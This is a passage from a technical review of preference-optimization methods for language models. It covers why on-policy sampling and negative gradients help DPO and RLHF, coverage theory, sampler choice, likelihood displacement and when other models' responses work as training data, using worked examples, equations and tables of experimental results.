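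Tajwar and colleagues studied when on-policy sampling matters and how much of the benefit comes from the loss. They define a negative gradient as a loss term that lowers the probability of particular responses. DPO, IPO and PPO all have one, but supervised fine-tuning on good responses does not.

Their simplest task is an artificial bandit problem. The policy sees one token and writes ten, choosing from a vocabulary of 100, and a known formula gives the reward. In one version the best responses are rare under the starting policy, and in the other they lie close to its favourite ones. A second group of tasks uses real language models but rewards only the length of the answer:

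- In the first length task, shorter answers are always better, so the policy has to move far from its usual length.
- In the second, the best length is the dataset's average of 203, which the starting model already produces.
- In the third, shorter is again better, and 95% of the preference data consist of unusually short responses.

The team controlled freshness by fixing each update at 64 responses and varying how many the policy generated before training on them. With 256 responses, the last of four updates used responses from a policy three updates old. Even this small delay slowed PPO on the first length task, and it did more harm with the skewed data. When the best length was the average one, freshness made almost no difference. The pattern was the same for REINFORCE, a simpler policy-gradient algorithm, and for reward-weighted regression (RWR), which fine-tunes on responses weighted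 by their exponentiated reward.

In Lanchantin and colleagues' mathematics runs, refreshes every 100 steps were frequent enough. But a policy that has to shorten its answers from a length of about 200 to almost nothing probably changes much faster, so its old samples would go out of date within a few updates.

PPO did about as well with eight training passes over a batch as with one, probably because of its clipping. Supervised learning on the best of several samples, which has no such protection, improved with two passes but got worse with many.

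Negative gradients helped under similar conditions. Offline DPO clearly beat fine-tuning on the chosen responses alone on the length tasks that required a large change in length, but the two methods were about equal when the best length was the average one. In the bandit problem, adding a term that lowered the probability of dispreferred responses to a supervised method closed its gap to IPO.

The table compares methods with and without each ingredient. Lower lengths are better, and the times are hours until training converged:

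| Method | Fresh samples | Negative gradient | Bandit reward | Length, first task | Length, skewed data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Offline DPO or IPO | No | Yes | 0.82 | 1.0 (1.3 h) | 11.8 (0.12 h) |
| On-policy RWR | Yes | No | 0.88 | 65.5 (15.5 h) | 15.8 (15.5 h) |
| PPO | Yes | Yes | 0.92 | 20.5 (4.84 h) | 15.8 (7.26 h) |
| On-policy DPO or IPO | Yes | Yes | 0.92 | 1.0 (0.4 h) | 0.0 (0.4 h) |

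On-policy DPO and IPO were the best or joint best in every column. In the first length task, offline DPO found an equally good solution but took three times as long. With the skewed data, it stopped early at a worse solution. The PPO and RWR lengths varied widely, so the order of the middle rows means little. The task is also too artificial to show that DPO beats PPO in general.

The full-scale experiments tested each ingredient separately. On AlpacaFarm, with a 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia model, fresher samples raised rewards for both REINFORCE and RWR. Offline DPO beat supervised fine-tuning on AlpacaFarm and on UltraFeedback, where the policy was a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model. The evidence that the two ingredients together help more than either alone comes from the bandit and length tasks.

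DPO made the chosen responses less likely in the AlpacaFarm run but more likely in the UltraFeedback run. Tajwar and colleagues attribute this difference to the larger model and to the greater contrast within UltraFeedback pairs, which may match a GPT-4 answer with one from GPT-3.5.

### Mode-seeking objectives

Tajwar and colleagues explain both benefits with two measures of the distance between the policy π and the ideal policy π*. The reverse KL divergence, KL(π‖π*), averages over the policy's own responses. The forward KL divergence, KL(π*‖π), averages over the responses of the ideal policy. Replacing the reward in the RLHF objective with its expression in terms of π* gives

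$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[r(x,y)\big]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\|\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})\;=\;\beta\log Z(x)-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\|\pi^*)$$

Z(x) does not depend on the policy, so maximizing the objective is the same as minimizing the reverse KL divergence. Supervised fine-tuning on selected responses minimizes a forward KL divergence whose target is the distribution of those responses.

If a model can represent the target exactly, both measures are lowest there. The difference lies in the route. Suppose each response has its own adjustable score, and a softmax function turns the scores into probabilities. Let p be a response's current probability, q its target probability and η the step size. One gradient step changes the log probability, up to a constant shared by all responses, by

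$$\text{forward: }\;\eta\,(q-p)\qquad\qquad \text{reverse: }\;\eta\,p\left(\log\frac{q}{p}+\mathrm{KL}(p\|q)\right)$$

The extra factor p in the reverse update reflects on-policy sampling, since a response that the policy writes more often receives more of the training. For example, a prompt may have two good answers, A and B, and a bad one, C. The policy often gives A but rarely B. One step with η = 1 has these effects:

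| Answer | Current probability | Target | After a forward KL step | After a reverse KL step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (good, common) | 0.30 | 0.49 | 0.46 | 0.67 |
| B (good, rare) | 0.05 | 0.49 | 0.10 | 0.07 |
| C (bad) | 0.65 | 0.02 | 0.44 | 0.26 |

The reverse step removes much more probability from the bad answer, C, than the forward step does, and gives nearly all of it to A, the good answer that is already more likely under the policy. Tajwar and colleagues call this behaviour mode-seeking, after the mode, the most likely value of a distribution. The forward step is mode-covering because it raises both good answers towards their targets, though it lowers the probability of C more slowly. After one reverse step, A is above its target, and only further training would shift the excess to B. Developers usually stop training long before either divergence reaches zero, so the choice of divergence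 affects the final model.

The claim that both ingredients are mode-seeking is exact for on-policy sampling but only a loose analogy for negative gradients. Offline DPO does not minimize the reverse KL divergence. Under the paper's lemma for such losses, a negative gradient widens the margin at least as much as training without one, for a suitable choice of rejected responses. Pushing down C alone would favour the mode, and one such step in the example raises A's odds against B from 6 to 7.7. But DPO weights the chosen and rejected terms equally, and in this simple model their side effects on other answers cancel.

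Mode-seeking also does little to promote responses that start out rare. If B's starting probability were 0.001, with C taking up the difference, the reverse update would raise its score by only 0.009, compared with 0.49 for the forward update. Zhao and colleagues make the same point more generally, describing online preference optimization as reshaping what a model already produces more than broadening it. Yet Tajwar and colleagues found that fresh samples helped most when the best responses were rare at the start. In their tasks, a policy can reach those responses gradually, for instance by writing slightly shorter answers in each batch. On-policy sampling would help much less on a problem without such intermediate steps.

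### How far the two studies carry

Tang and colleagues kept the loss fixed and changed the source and order of the data, so their replay test is more direct evidence for on-policy sampling than the work of Tajwar and colleagues, who showed that its value depends on the task. The condition Tajwar and colleagues identified might explain the Chatbot Arena exception if good answers to those prompts were already common in the offline data, but neither group tested this.

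Both studies used small or old models, mostly T5 models with 770 million parameters at Google DeepMind and Pythia models with 1.4 billion in the AlpacaFarm tests. They also used trained preference or reward models instead of human judges, and a simulated judge may be easier than a human for a model of the same family to predict. Tajwar and colleagues did not vary the quality of the reward model, although a poor one could badly misdirect an online policy.

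The offline data were also unusual. Tang and colleagues' starting model had trained on both answers in every pair, so their offline runs had less mismatch between model and data than runs that use answers downloaded from other models. But the answers in their data lacked most of what a stronger teacher could have added. Several later papers, including *Is On-Policy Data always the Best Choice* (2025), question whether fresh samples are always better.

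### Later tests on newer models

Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) ran the closest replication in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, using DPO for both offline and online training on Reddit summaries. They trained a reward model on the same pairs and from the same starting checkpoint as the offline policy. The runs they call online used one-round regeneration, in which the starting policy wrote 25 responses to each prompt and the reward model picked the best and the worst. With the same settings and number of updates, these runs clearly beat offline DPO over three training seeds, as judged by GPT-4o.

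A further round of training on fresh responses, starting from the offline DPO policy, also beat a second pass over the original pairs. That round replaced the reference model too, so the fresh responses may not account for all of the improvement. Adding regenerated pairs for new prompts almost tripled the data but hardly helped.

In another experiment, Swamy and colleagues replaced the original pairs with samples from the starting model, labelled by GPT-4o. Offline DPO on these pairs then performed about as well as DPO on regenerated ones. Tang and colleagues' results predict this, since both datasets now matched the starting policy. A new round with samples from the trained policy still improved performance.

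Swamy and colleagues dispute that on-policy data is valuable in itself. They argue that a reward model's labels on new samples contain no human preferences beyond those in the original pairs, so an ideal learner would not need them. They attribute the gain from on-policy sampling to reward models being easier to learn than policies. Other theoretical work, such as *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (2026), attributes the gain to coverage that improves from one batch to the next.

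Swamy and colleagues used Pythia models from 2023. *Humanline* (Liu, Muennighoff and Ethayarajh, 2025) compared online and offline training on the newer Llama-3-8B-Instruct, with the same prompts, reward model and number of examples. On AlpacaEval 2, online versions of DPO, GRPO and KTO (a loss for unpaired feedback) had win rates 1.3 to 1.6 times those of the offline versions. However, only the online versions updated their reference model during training.

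Liu and colleagues then modified offline training by replacing the reference model at regular intervals with the policy from one step earlier and limiting each token's log ratio to between −1.5 and 1.5. With both changes, training on the same offline data matched online training. Most of the improvement came from updating the reference model, but that alone did not close the gap.

The offline responses were already close to the policy, so this result doesn't necessarily contradict the replay test. In three-quarters of them, the starting model gave the tokens an average log probability above −0.36, which corresponds to a typical token probability of about 0.70 or higher. Training on the least likely quarter gave significantly worse results. The finding is stronger evidence that a good loss works with moderately off-policy data than that the source of the responses doesn't matter. In mathematics,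 a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model trained with GRPO did worse when it generated responses only every 64 steps, and the two changes again closed the gap.

*Mitigating Reward Over-optimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms with Importance Sampling* (2025) has a similar aim and reweights offline pairs to estimate an on-policy loss. *Alignment through Meta-Weighted Online Sampling* (2025) found that online and hybrid methods significantly outperformed offline ones on Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, but it compared complete methods and did not isolate the effect of sampling.

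*On-Policy Supervised Fine-Tuning for Efficient Reasoning* (2026) trains a reasoning model to solve problems with less text. The model writes eight solutions per question and learns only from correct ones of at most 3,500 tokens. When it resampled throughout 50 training steps, its solutions became much shorter and accuracy held up. When each dataset was instead generated in advance, with the same filter and number of questions, its solutions became only modestly shorter and it lost substantial accuracy. The training loss has no negative gradient, so fresh samples can matter a great deal even for purely supervised training. In Tang and colleagues' best-of-two runs, by contrast, the shuffled replay matched online training. But their replayed data contained responses from the whole course of an online run, while a dataset generated in advance contains none from the later, improved policies.

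## Theoretical explanations of the on-policy advantage

Suppose a prompt has three possible responses, A, B and C, which the reference model gives with probabilities of 0.45, 0.45 and 0.10. The dataset contains one label for this prompt, that A beats B. Two policies fit this label equally well at β = 0.1:

| Model | A | B | C | DPO loss | KL from the reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.10 | 0.693 | 0 |
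| First policy | 0.89 | 0.01 | 0.10 | 0.494 | 0.57 |
| Second policy | 0.089 | 0.001 | 0.91 | 0.494 | 1.86 |

Both policies make A 89 times as likely as B, and the DPO loss depends only on that ratio. Yet the second policy answers C 91% of the time, and nobody has judged C. Unlike the third response in Xu, Fu and colleagues' example, C is a response the reference model sometimes gives.

DPO treats β log(π/π_ref) as a response's reward, up to a constant. The label fixes only the difference between A's and B's rewards, so C's reward can differ between policies. It is 0.07 below A's under the first policy and 0.38 above A's under the second. Because β is small, this change of 0.45 multiplies the odds of C against A by 91.

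Sampling from the second policy brings C into the next batch. With eight responses per prompt, there is a 53% chance that C appears together with A or B, so that a labeller can compare them. If A wins, the new pair has a loss of 0.66 under the first policy and 0.90 under the second, so training now favours the first policy. If C wins, the move towards C was an improvement. With only two responses per prompt, the chance of such a comparison falls to 16%, because both responses are usually C.

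### The coverage that offline DPO needs

Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024), in *The Importance of Online Data*, measure coverage by how much more likely a policy can make a response than the reference model does:

$$\max_{x,y}\frac{\pi(y|x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y|x)}\le C$$

Global coverage requires this bound for every possible policy. In the example, C is 10, because a policy that always gives the third response makes it ten times as likely as it is under the reference model. C is far larger for language models. If the reference model gives each token of a 100-token response a probability of 0.1, a policy that always writes this response makes C at least 10¹⁰⁰. Local coverage requires the bound only for policies within a certain KL divergence of the reference model.

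The theorems assume that preferences follow the Bradley-Terry model, that true rewards are bounded and that the reference model wrote the responses in the dataset. The learned reward has a mean squared error of ε on those responses. The table shows how far the final policy can fall short of the best value of the RLHF objective:

| Method | Coverage | Largest shortfall |
|---|---|---|
| Offline DPO | Global, with constant C_glo | Order of C_glo √ε |
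| Offline DPO | Not global | Unlimited |
| RLHF with a bounded reward model | Local, with constant C_loc | Order of C_loc √ε |

Even a tiny error in the rewards can make a DPO policy's KL divergence from the reference model infinite. Suppose the reference model gives only two responses, and the policy underestimates both rewards by 0.01. At β = 0.1, each response gets e^(−0.1), or 90.5%, of its ideal probability. The other 9.5% can go to a third response that the reference model never gives, which makes the divergence infinite. RLHF avoids this because it measures the KL penalty on the policy's own responses. If the reward model's scores lie between −R′ and R′, the trained policy's KL divergence cannot exceed 2R′/β.

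The separation between the methods is less sharp than the table suggests. With R′ = 1 and β = 0.1, the KL limit is 20, and the exact RLHF solution can make a response up to e²⁰, or 485 million, times as likely as the reference model does. Song and colleagues therefore have to assume that the local constant is reasonably small. They also bound the reward model's scores but not DPO's implicit reward, and they acknowledge that RLHF would fail on the same counterexample if the reward model were unbounded. They defend the bound by noting that developers routinely clip or normalize rewards. They leave methods that label new responses, such as iterative DPO, to future work.

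Experiments with the hybrid method HyPO show that unlabelled samples from the current policy can supply part of the online advantage, but not all of it. HyPO runs DPO on the fixed pairs and uses the new samples only to estimate the KL penalty. On Reddit summaries with a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model, it raised the win rate from DPO's 44.4% to 50.5% and cut the KL divergence from 69 to 49, but it still performed worse than PPO.

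Offline methods can also relax the coverage requirement. *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (Barla, Nevali and colleagues, 2026) trains several adapters with a DPO-style loss on separate parts of the data. It corrects the models' probabilities to a common scale, then takes the lowest one for each response. Suppose the two policies in the example formed such an ensemble, and A and B were equally common in the data. The correction would make the policies agree on A and B, and the minimum would keep the first policy's lower value for C. After rescaling, the result would be the first policy.

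With this rule, the data need to cover only the policy that training aims to match, not every policy. The proof applies to a finite table of prompts and responses, but Barla and colleagues also report consistent gains over DPO on models with 7 to 34 billion parameters.

### Coverage that improves with each round

Song and colleagues' theorems treat coverage as fixed, whereas *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* follows how it changes during iterative DPO with a fixed reference model. In this setting, the log ratio between the policy and the reference model is a weighted sum of d known features, apart from a normalizing term, and some choice of weights gives the target policy. Each round's new labels follow the true Bradley-Terry probabilities. Here the constant C compares how much the features vary under the target policy with how much they vary in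 the sampled responses. If C is 10,000, the features may vary in some direction 10,000 times less in the samples than under the target policy, so the samples contain little information about that direction.

Let r_k be the distance between the current and target weights after round k, and n the number of pairs per round. The paper's error bound then has the form

$$r_{k+1}^2=\frac{c\,C(r_k)}{n}$$

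where c collects the remaining factors. As the policy approaches the target, C(r) falls towards 1, so the next batch is more informative even though it is no larger.

For example, if the starting distance is 5, c/n is 1/4,000 and C(r) is e^(2r) (the paper's crudest bound), three rounds reduce the distance to 2.35, then 0.17, then 0.019. If the starting model generated all three batches, the same formula would give a distance of 1.35.

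To reach a distance of ε, an offline learner needs on the order of C/ε² pairs in the worst case, where C is the constant at the start. If β is about 1/R, where R is the starting distance, on-policy DPO needs about log(R/ε) rounds and a total number of pairs that is roughly the larger of R²/ε² and C log(R/ε). Both methods need about C pairs before they can learn much. Under a slightly stronger assumption, the paper recommends large batches at the start, when coverage is poor, and at the end, when precision matters.

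The same paper shows that well-chosen offline data can replace many of these rounds. If half of each batch comes from the current policy and half from a fixed distribution that spreads samples across all feature directions, two rounds are enough, however poor the initial coverage. Finding that distribution requires a calculation over all possible responses to every prompt, which is impossible for a language model. But the result suggests that pairs help because they are informative, whether or not the current policy generated them.

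In the paper's experiment on Reddit summaries, on-policy DPO kept improving over five rounds, while five passes over the first round's pairs soon stopped helping and then made performance worse. With Llama-3-8B-Instruct, three on-policy rounds reached 45.4% on length-controlled AlpacaEval 2, compared with 41.3% for three offline passes. The reference model stayed fixed, but each on-policy round also used new labels from a separate reward model.

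### Choosing which pairs to compare

Shi, Zhou and Du (2024), in *The Crucial Role of Samplers in Online Direct Preference Optimization*, ask how quickly gradient descent corrects the implicit reward. Let δ be the error in the reward difference between two responses. Their main theorems assume a separate adjustable score for every response, rewards between 0 and 1 and exact gradients without sampling noise. The bounds on the error are:

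| Sampling rule | Largest error after T updates | After 5 updates |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform pairs | 0.588^T | 0.07 |
| Mixture guided by the policy's implicit reward | 0.611^(2^T − 1) | 2 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Mixture guided by the true reward | 0.5^(2^T − 1) | 5 × 10⁻¹⁰ |

The difference comes from the slope of the logistic function σ. If the true rewards of a pair differ by z, its correction is roughly σ′(z)δ. The slope is 0.25 at z = 0 and 0.197 at z = 1, so uniform sampling corrects close pairs faster than lopsided ones, and no single learning rate removes all the errors at once. Sampling pairs in proportion to the inverse slope evens out the corrections:

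$$\frac{1}{\sigma'(z)}=2+e^{z}+e^{-z}$$

The constant 2 corresponds to uniform pairs, and the exponential terms to pairs in which one response is more likely to have a high reward and the other a low one. Since z is at most 1, the rule draws the most lopsided pairs only 27% more often than ties. With noisy gradients, Shi and colleagues prove only that the mixtures reach an error proportional to the noise.

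The faster rate comes from the mixtures, not from on-policy sampling itself. Shi and colleagues classify both DPO on the reference model's responses and on-policy DPO as uniform sampling over different sets of likely responses. They treat selecting the best and worst of several samples as an approximation to the reward-guided part of the mixture, which gives some theoretical support to the selection rule in Dong and colleagues' recipe.

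A separate lemma explains better why the policy's own responses matter. If V* is the best value of the RLHF objective and V the current policy's value, then

$$V^*-V\;\le\;\mathbb{E}_{\,y\sim\pi^*,\;y'\sim\pi}\big[\delta(y,y')\big]$$

Reward errors lower performance only when they affect responses that the best policy or the current policy tends to give. Of these two policies, only the current one is available to sample from. In the example, an error in the reward for C matters much more for the second policy than for the first, because the second gives that response 91% of the time.

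Shi and colleagues compared the samplers over three rounds on two datasets. The same reward model labelled the pairs and determined the win rates:

| Source of the pairs | Safe-RLHF (%) | Iterative-Prompt (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 73.3 | 79.0 |
| Current policy | 78.3 | 83.5 |
| Mixture based on the theory | 80.7 | 84.4 |

The convergence theorem does not explain most of the gain, which came from switching to the current policy. The mixture added 2.4 points on one dataset and 0.9 on the other, but the 0.9-point gain is smaller than the standard deviations.

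### Why the chosen response can lose probability

The example also illustrates preference displacement, which some papers call likelihood displacement. Under the second policy, A's probability has fallen from 0.45 to 0.089, even though A won its only comparison. Plain gradient descent would not cause this if each response had its own score, because DPO would raise A's score and lower B's by the same amount. Once A was 89 times as likely as B, the probabilities would be about 0.97, 0.01 and 0.02.

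The result changes for a language model because its responses share parameters. Suppose training can only adjust how strongly the model favours a confident tone, and the level of confidence is 0 in B, 1 in A and 2 in C. Making A 89 times as likely as B then also multiplies the odds of C against A by 89. The probabilities become 0.048 for A, 0.001 for B and 0.951 for C, so A loses most of its probability to C, which appears in no preference pair.

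This can be good generalization. If confident answers are better, C is the best response, and DPO has found it without a label. Song and colleagues simulated such a case with 100 responses described by 16 features. The preference pairs covered only half of them and left out the best one. Both DPO and online reinforcement learning made the preferred responses in the data less likely and the unseen best response more likely. A falling log probability for the chosen responses is therefore a reason to inspect what the policy now writes, but it does not by itself prove that the policy has become worse.

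Yan, Miao and colleagues (2024), in *3D-Properties*, explain the harmful cases through the gradients of the DPO loss:

$$\frac{\partial L/\partial \pi(y_r|x)}{\partial L/\partial \pi(y_c|x)}=-\frac{\pi(y_c|x)}{\pi(y_r|x)}$$

When the chosen response is 89 times as likely as the rejected one, DPO's gradient with respect to the rejected probability is 89 times as large as its gradient with respect to the chosen probability. Yan and colleagues conclude that DPO gradually stops controlling the chosen response's probability and mainly lowers that of the rejected response. The chosen response's probability can fall too, because the two responses often share tokens. However, the gradients with respect to the log probabilities are equal in size, so the argument also depends on the two probabilities sharing model parameters.

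Yan and colleagues observed the pattern in a small neural network with four prompts and ten responses, two of which were left out of the preference pairs. The chosen responses first became more likely, then less likely, while the two unseen responses gained probability. They argue that on-policy pairs should delay this decline because the rejected responses start with a higher probability, which takes longer to approach zero.

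A new round of sampling also replaces rejected responses that the policy almost never produces now with mistakes it still makes. It can pair C with A, and if A wins, training reduces the preference for a confident tone. But if the labeller favours that tone too much, fresh samples will strengthen the drift towards it.

### How old preferences can label new responses

A labeller trained only on the original preference pairs, as in the main experiments by Tang and colleagues and by Swamy and colleagues, adds no new information about human preferences when it judges C. This follows from the data processing inequality, a theorem that processing data cannot add information about their source.

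Swamy and colleagues prove that, under ideal conditions, training a reward model first does not change the final policy. The conditions are that reward models and policies can express exactly the same reward functions, and that training always finds the exact optimum. RLHF with an entropy bonus in place of the reference model then gives the same policy as fitting the policy directly to the preferences. With a reference model, RLHF and DPO also give the same policy, provided that the policy class contains the best solution. Both results hold for any amount of data and any coverage.

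With a linear loss, SPIN has the same average gradient as supervised fine-tuning. The log-probability gradients of a model's own samples average to zero, so fresh samples add only noise to the gradient.

Swamy and colleagues propose that online training still wins in practice because a verifier, which judges a finished response, is often simpler to learn than a generator, which has to write one. In their maze example, a model can learn to judge routes from just some examples that reach the goal without crossing a wall, each preferred to other routes, whereas learning to walk the maze directly requires data on the right direction at every cell.

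DPO's implicit reward does not avoid the harder task, because it is a sum of log probabilities over tokens. To choose a token well, the policy has to take account of every way the response could continue. With β = 1 and the reference model left out, the value of writing token a after the partial response s is

$$Q(s,a)=\log\sum_{y\ \text{beginning with}\ s,a} e^{\,r(y)}$$

A simple reward function r can have a complicated Q-function Q. The policy follows directly from Q, but calculating Q from r requires solving a reinforcement-learning problem. DPO fits the complicated function directly to the preference pairs. RLHF first learns the simple reward and then uses computation to find a policy that is optimal for it. If neural networks need fewer examples to learn simple functions than complicated ones, RLHF in effect searches only among policies that are optimal for simple rewards.

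### Tests of the simple-verifier explanation

Several of Swamy and colleagues' results on Reddit summaries support this explanation. They trained three kinds of reward model from the same checkpoint on the same pairs. A model that gives the whole response one score classified held-out pairs best, followed by a model that adds up token log probabilities, then DPO's implicit reward. The order was the same when each model picked the best of many new samples. Reward models much smaller than the policy picked about as well as larger ones, which suggests that judging these summaries is fairly easy.

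If this explanation is right, online training should lose its advantage when judging is as hard as writing. In the first of two tests of this, Swamy and colleagues shortened the task to two-word summaries, with GPT-4o as both the source of the pairs and the judge. A round of online DPO then improved the offline policy's win rate by at most about one percentage point.

The next experiment used normal summaries but based the reward on ROUGE-L, which measures how many words of a human-written summary appear in the same order in the model's summary. A perfect verifier would need the human summary for every prompt, and could then generate a summary by copying it. Online DPO did not improve the results, although another pass of offline DPO still helped slightly.

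The advantage should also vanish with unlimited preference data, since the data would then specify the right policy everywhere. In the experiments, the gap stayed at 10 to 12 points as the dataset grew. Swamy and colleagues infer that closing the gap in summarization would take far more data than they had. The result is compatible with their explanation but does not confirm the prediction.

### Where the explanations disagree

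The two vanishing cases are weaker evidence for the simple-verifier explanation than they first seem. There are far fewer plausible two-word summaries than full-length ones, so a fixed dataset covers them better, and coverage theory also predicts a smaller gap. With ROUGE-L, the reward model may simply have been inaccurate, and every explanation that relies on its labels then predicts little gain. Other experiments separate the explanations better:

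| Experiment | Coverage predicts | A simpler verifier predicts | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh responses used only for the KL penalty | A large gain | Little gain | A partial gain |
| Starting model's responses, labelled by GPT-4o or by a reward model trained on those labels | Equal performance | An advantage for the reward model | About equal performance |
| Equal data, same checkpoint, two forms of reward model | No difference in accuracy | Higher accuracy for the single score | Higher accuracy for the single score |

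The second row suggests that the reward model's labels are no better than the original ones for responses from the same source. In that experiment, the gain appeared only when the reward model labelled samples from the trained policy. The third row helps to explain how a reward model trained only on old preferences could produce this gain. Together, the results favour an explanation in which the reward model generalises from old preferences to new responses better than DPO does, and sampling from the policy identifies which new responses need labels.

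Results on mathematics problems with known answers support the coverage part of the explanation. Checking the answers adds information about every new solution without a learned reward model. Fresh samples still helped in experiments by Pang and colleagues and by Lanchantin and colleagues, so an on-policy advantage does not require a learned verifier.

Neither explanation predicts the result of Tang and colleagues' replay test. Training a small policy on an online run's data in shuffled order removed most of the benefit, even though coverage and labels stayed the same. Order can matter only because real training stops before reaching an exact optimum, so the result favours explanations based on the training process, such as mode-seeking or Shi and colleagues' lemma about errors on the current policy's responses.

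A variant of the two-word experiment could separate the effects of coverage and verifier simplicity more cleanly by removing the best summaries from the offline pairs and leaving the task unchanged. The online advantage should return if coverage is the main cause, but stay close to zero if the main cause is the relative difficulty of judging and writing.

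## When responses from other models work as well

According to coverage theory, the training pairs only need to contain informative responses, which other models can also write. In several experiments from 2025 and 2026, models trained on pairs written entirely by other models improved at least as much as they did when trained on their own samples.

### Strong and weak starting models

*RLHF Workflow* lacked a control that relabels the old responses with the same labeller as the new ones. *Is On-Policy Data always the Best Choice*, from the Harbin Institute of Technology in Shenzhen, supplies it. The off-policy pairs were UltraFeedback's responses, written by other models and relabelled by PairRM. For the on-policy pairs, the model in training answered the same prompts and PairRM labelled its responses. Each model went through two rounds of DPO, with every combination of the two sources.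 The scores are length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2:

| Source in round 1, then round 2 | Llama-3-8B-Instruct (%) | Zephyr-7B, supervised fine-tuning only (%) | Phi-2, 2.7B (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 24.6 | 8.1 | 5.8 |
| Other models | 27.7 | 20.8 | 6.0 |
| Own | 34.0 | 13.7 | 4.2 |
| Other models, other models | 27.8 | 23.8 | 6.4 |
| Other models, own | 40.6 | 33.3 | 4.9 |
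| Own, other models | 36.4 | 22.2 | 5.7 |
| Own, own | 44.5 | 19.2 | 5.6 |

In the first round, Llama-3 gained three times as much from its own responses as from UltraFeedback's. Zephyr gained less from its own responses (5.6 points) than from UltraFeedback's (12.7 points). But after a round on UltraFeedback, Zephyr gained 12.5 points from its own responses and only 3.0 from a second pass over UltraFeedback. Phi-2 did slightly better with other models' responses throughout, but it barely improved with either source.

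The paper explains this by dividing alignment into two stages. In the "preference injection" stage, the model has learned little about the labeller's preferences and needs varied responses to learn them. In the "preference fine-tuning" stage, it can already write good responses, and quality matters more than variety. To test this, the researchers trained Zephyr on responses from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which were better than UltraFeedback's but less varied. Zephyr gained only 5.4 points from them when it started from the supervised model, but 8.6 when it had first been trained for a round on UltraFeedback. Training on Zephyr's own responses still worked better at that point, but only after correcting for length. The uncorrected win rates were 36.9% and 37.0%.

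### A test for the boundary between the stages

The researchers also propose a way to decide which source to use before training. For each prompt, the labeller compares two of the policy's responses with two from the other source, which makes four comparisons. If V_on and V_off count the wins of each side, the score is

$$s=\frac{V_{\mathrm{on}}}{V_{\mathrm{on}}+V_{\mathrm{off}}}$$

The policy should train on its own responses if the score is above 0.5 and on the other models' responses if it is below. (The paper's caption puts V_off in the numerator, but its algorithm and results fit only the version used here.) The reasoning is that the labeller's preferences define an ideal distribution, proportional to exp(r), and that training should use whichever source is closer to it. A thousand prompts are enough to estimate the score with a standard error of at most 1.6 percentage points.

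Llama-3 scored 0.62 at the start. Zephyr started at 0.40 and rose to 0.66 after a round on UltraFeedback. Phi-2, Qwen2.5-1.5B and Pythia-6.9B never exceeded 0.47. With three starting points for each of the five models, the score correctly predicted the better source in 14 of 15 cases, although the differences for Pythia were under a point. The exception was Zephyr after a round on its own responses.

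However, the score measures the quality of responses, while the first stage is supposed to depend on their variety. By this score, the untrained Zephyr should presumably have learned from Llama-3's responses rather than its own, yet both sets brought almost the same gain. The score also failed badly once with SLiC-HF, another preference loss. Llama-3 scored 0.66 after a round on UltraFeedback, but training on its own responses then cut its win rate from 28.9% to 12.7%. The test is a useful first check for DPO, but it is weaker evidence that training has two stages.

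### Learning from two weak responses

A preference pair can be useful even if neither response is better than the policy's own. In *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) propose that a consistent difference in quality within each pair can be enough. Their definition covers cases where supervised fine-tuning on the chosen responses would hurt the model or at best not help, but preference training on the pairs makes the model's responses better than the chosen ones.

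A deliberately artificial experiment shows the mechanism. DPO taught Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct whether to use more or fewer bold section headings, but not how many. The model originally averaged 5.9 headings per response, and fine-tuning on responses with three headings reduced that to 4.4. DPO on pairs that preferred three headings to two raised it to 81.1, with nearly every word turned into a heading. Reversing the pairs cut the average to 1.1, while pairs with equal numbers of headings left it almost unchanged.

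The main experiment started from Tülu-3-8B-SFT, the supervised version of an open 8-billion-parameter model. One small model answered all the prompts for the chosen side, and an even smaller model from the same family supplied the rejected side. No judge looked at the responses. The scores are averages over 11 benchmarks:

| Preference pairs | Score of the model that wrote the chosen responses | Tülu after DPO |
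|---|---|---|
| None | – | 57.2 |
| Qwen 2.5, 1.5B over 0.5B | 45.8 | 59.3 |
| Llama 3.2, 3B over 1B | 55.5 | 61.1 |
| Qwen 2.5, 3B over 1.5B | 57.5 | 63.4 |
| Original Tülu 3 preference data | – | 63.0 |

The original data used models with at least 70 billion parameters and about $10,000 worth of GPT-4o judgments. Generating the new pairs took around 6% as much computation. On 80.5% of pairs, GPT-4o's labels matched the rule that the larger model's response is better, and training on those labels instead of the rule's gave a score of 62.9.

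The weak models were worse than Tülu on average, but not at every skill. Qwen 2.5 3B scored 63.1 on MATH, twice Tülu's 31.2, so its responses could have added mathematical knowledge. The Llama pairs are cleaner evidence that a weaker model's responses can help, because Llama 3.2 3B was slightly worse than Tülu at GSM8K (75.7% against 76.0%), but its pairs raised Tülu to 81.5%.

Geng and colleagues then tried all 21 pairings of seven Qwen 2.5 models. Results improved as the quality difference grew to about 0.55 points on GPT-4o's five-point scale, then levelled off. Training Tülu on pairs from the 72-billion-parameter model and the 32- or 14-billion one made it worse, and the probability of both responses fell during training. Training on pairs from a strong policy had likewise improved Tang and colleagues' starting model little. If both responses are far better than the policy's own, lowering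 the probability of the rejected one discourages good behaviour.

### When the difference points the right way

Geng and colleagues prove a version of the hypothesis for logistic regression, a simple classifier that is a vector of weights. A student learns to prefer the labels of one teacher to those of a worse teacher. Let α₀, α_c and α_r be the cosines of the angles between the true weights and those of the student, the better teacher and the worse one. Let e₀, e_c and e_r be the parts of their unit-length weight vectors that are perpendicular to the truth, in other words their errors. The student improves if

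$$\kappa=(\alpha_c-\alpha_r)(1-\alpha_0^2)-\alpha_0\,\langle e_0,\;e_c-e_r\rangle>0$$

and training stops early enough. The first term is the useful signal, and it depends on the gap between the teachers, not on how good either one is. The second is the harm done if the teachers' difference reinforces the student's own errors.

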